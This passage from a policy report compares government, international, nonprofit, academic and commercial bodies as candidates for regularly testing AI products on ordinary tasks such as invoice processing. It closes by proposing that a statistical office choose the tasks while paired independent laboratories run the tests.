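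Politicians from both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in a letter that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why the government had blocked reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly left out censorship and propaganda, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told CAISI to study them.

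The government has been just as secretive about its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that when the government announced in August that the framework was finished, it did not even give a starting date. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text from four agencies on August 7 and later sued. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks".

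By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit that month. Freedom-of-information requests are too slow to replace a report with a fixed publication date.

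### Money, leadership and a second program at NIST

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News, or a little over a sixth according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year until 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even $20 million would barely cover the report on 100 tasks and would leave nothing for tests of dangerous abilities.

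The center's leadership is even less stable. The center lost one director in April after four days and another in July after about three months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement could bring the center more influence and money, but it would also make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses a favored company.

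Ordinary work is also outside the center's main mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists unclassified tests of national security risks, such as hacking and chemical weapons, and assessments of American and foreign systems. Under one agreement that comes closer to office work, the center is to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI for a government service called USAi.

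A separate NIST program, the AI Technology Evaluation, looks more promising. Announced in July, it will grade models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, so it doesn't depend on CAISSI. NIST has done this kind of work for decades. Its facial recognition tests have compared named companies' products on data the developers could not see, and it has kept publishing results under presidents of both parties. If the selected areas included invoices or translation, the new program could produce something close to a task-level report. It's too early to tell which tasks it will cover or whether the leading AI companies will take part.

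### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has published more about leading American models than the American center has. In its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, for example, the institute found that both OpenAI models broke through its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

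The institute's report discloses several facts that readers need to interpret the result: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute deserves some trust for admitting its mistake. It also concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability, so it was checking a company's claim as well as measuring performance.

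The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, covers longer-term changes. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. On apprentice-level hacking tasks, for instance, the models' average success rate had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The report shows how fast a field is moving better than a single test does, but it doesn't help anyone choose a product.

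The institute has a larger budget, early access to some models and experienced staff, so it could clearly run task-level tests. But its job is security, and it would need a new mandate and more money to test models on bookkeeping. It also belongs to a government department and depends on companies for voluntary access to unreleased models, so a minister or a developer could make its work harder. Its dependence on companies matters much less for released products, because it could buy subscriptions.

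### The OECD's ability scales

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, already measures AI across a broad range of abilities. It published its AI capability indicators in June 2025, after about five years of work with more than 50 experts, including computer scientists and psychologists. There are nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking
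- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each has five levels, from abilities that computers have long had (level 1) to matching the full human ability (level 5). Experts described each level, then judged which one the best AI systems had reached. They used benchmark results where good ones existed and their own judgement elsewhere. In the first edition, AI reached level 3 in language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and level 2 in the other five.

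Five levels are easy for a minister to understand, and a change from 2 to 3 is supposed to reflect a real difference in what AI can do. But an index with so few levels rarely changes. A product could go from approving 27% of faulty invoices to approving 2% without reaching a new level in anything. The ratings also go out of date quickly when experts have to agree on them. The first edition described the technology of late 2024, and since then a mathematician has used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

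The OECD's 2026 work on mapping the scales to occupations should make them more useful to people planning training or careers. If a job needs level 4 social interaction and AI is at level 2, people have reason to doubt that AI will soon do the whole job. The levels don't show whether a particular product can do a given part of the job, and two products at the same level could differ greatly. The OECD would be better at helping countries agree on definitions than at testing products every quarter.

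### Testers outside government

Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI have the skill to run the tests, and they publish results that companies dislike. But they depend on donors, and donors who care mainly about catastrophic risks may not want to pay for years of tests on tasks like processing invoices. A nonprofit could take on the work if it had a long-term contract.

Universities have more freedom to publish, and research groups have created many of the best benchmarks. Keeping a test going is harder for them because grants end, students graduate, and repeating last year's test rarely earns a doctorate. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Its popularity made it expensive to run as a student project, and in 2025 it became a company.

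Commercial testers are the quickest, and their funding lasts as long as customers want what they sell. The risk is that their best customers may be the companies they test. Scale AI sells data to AI developers and has also begun to supply tests to the government. In October it released DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry and the first from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The conflict of interest is less serious when a company writes a test under such a partnership than when it decides which customers' scores to publish.

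Industry bodies can keep a series of reports going for years when their members want a common measure. MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware runs AI, has published results regularly since 2018. Companies submit their own results under shared rules, and rivals can check them. But companies choose whether to take part and what to submit, so buyers can't assume a missing result would have been good.

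An industry body could also represent people who lose money when a product fails. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have good reason to want honest results. Accounting firms, or insurers that cover mistakes made by AI, could fund tests for the same reason. They would probably start with tasks where mistakes are expensive, so somebody else would have to test the tasks that matter to schools and households.

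### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements about how well each candidate could run regular public tests of released products on ordinary work. They would be different for secret tests of hacking ability, because CAISI and the British institute have a much bigger advantage there. The last row is for a national statistical office, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which so far does not test AI.

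| Candidate | Access | Independence | Skill | Steady funding | Breadth of tasks | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Good | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Unproven | Fair | Good | Fair | Unproven | Unproven |
| UK AI Security Institute | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| OECD | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good, but not task by task | Good |
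| Nonprofits | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Universities | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Commercial testers | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Bodies run by AI companies | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Statistical office | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Good |

Skill at testing AI is the easiest of these requirements to meet. The main argument for dividing the work is that the candidates with the most skill tend to lack a broad mandate or stable funding, while the statistical office has both but little experience with AI.

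### Dividing the work

Under a divided arrangement, a statistical office would choose the tasks, independent laboratories would run the tests, and the law would require companies to give access. For invoices, it might work like this:

1. The statistical office chooses the task and collects real invoices from a sample of firms. It removes the names and announces the products, minimum standards and publication date.
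2. It assigns two laboratories by lot. Each buys ordinary accounts and runs the products in the same week.
3. The companies allow automated testing, identify the version that customers are using, and disclose any changes during that week.
4. The office publishes all the results on the promised date. The laboratories can publish their own analysis from that day too.

A statistical office is well suited to the first step because it already persuades businesses to share confidential records and knows how to draw a fair sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys what different jobs require. Choosing the tasks before anyone has seen the scores would also prevent much of the selective reporting that distorts companies' own figures.

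If two laboratories test each product, readers can check one laboratory's results against the other's. Product B, from the invoice example, had a margin of error of 1.2 points from luck alone on a fixed set of 200 invoices. The difference between two laboratories' scores on those invoices would have a margin of 1.7 points (1.2 × √2). If the scores were five points apart, the laboratories had probably set up the product differently, and they could look for the cause before readers relied on either score. The second test would add only $2,000 per product in computing costs.

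The laboratories' money shouldn't come directly from the companies they test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) recommends a solution for AI safety audits that would also work here. A federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But the fees would be optional, and a company that disliked its results could stop paying. A compulsory fee based on sales would provide steadier funding and avoid charging a start-up as much as OpenAI.

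Forcing companies to give access is the hardest part politically, but task-level reports need little of it. Testers can buy the products, as American safety regulators buy cars from dealers for crash tests. They still need the companies' permission to automate the tests and honest information about versions. Where no law requires companies to provide these, governments could make them a condition of buying a company's AI. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, but not to find out how well a chatbot does tasks such as bookkeeping.

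Unreleased models would need a different arrangement because a laboratory can't buy them. Embedded evaluators are better placed to compare these models with the public versions. The evaluators could use the same tasks, but sending secret invoices to more people would increase the chance of a leak.

The weakest point of this arrangement is the statistical office's independence, at least in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent. A government that fires a statistician over employment figures could also fire one over a low score for an important American product.

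The laboratories' right to publish is the best protection against that. If the office missed its announced date, they could release the results themselves, as long as their contracts guaranteed this right and they had been paid in advance. They could not keep the series going for long without new tasks, but the office would have published 50 old invoices and the full method with every edition. A foundation, a university or another country's statistical office could use these to restart the series.
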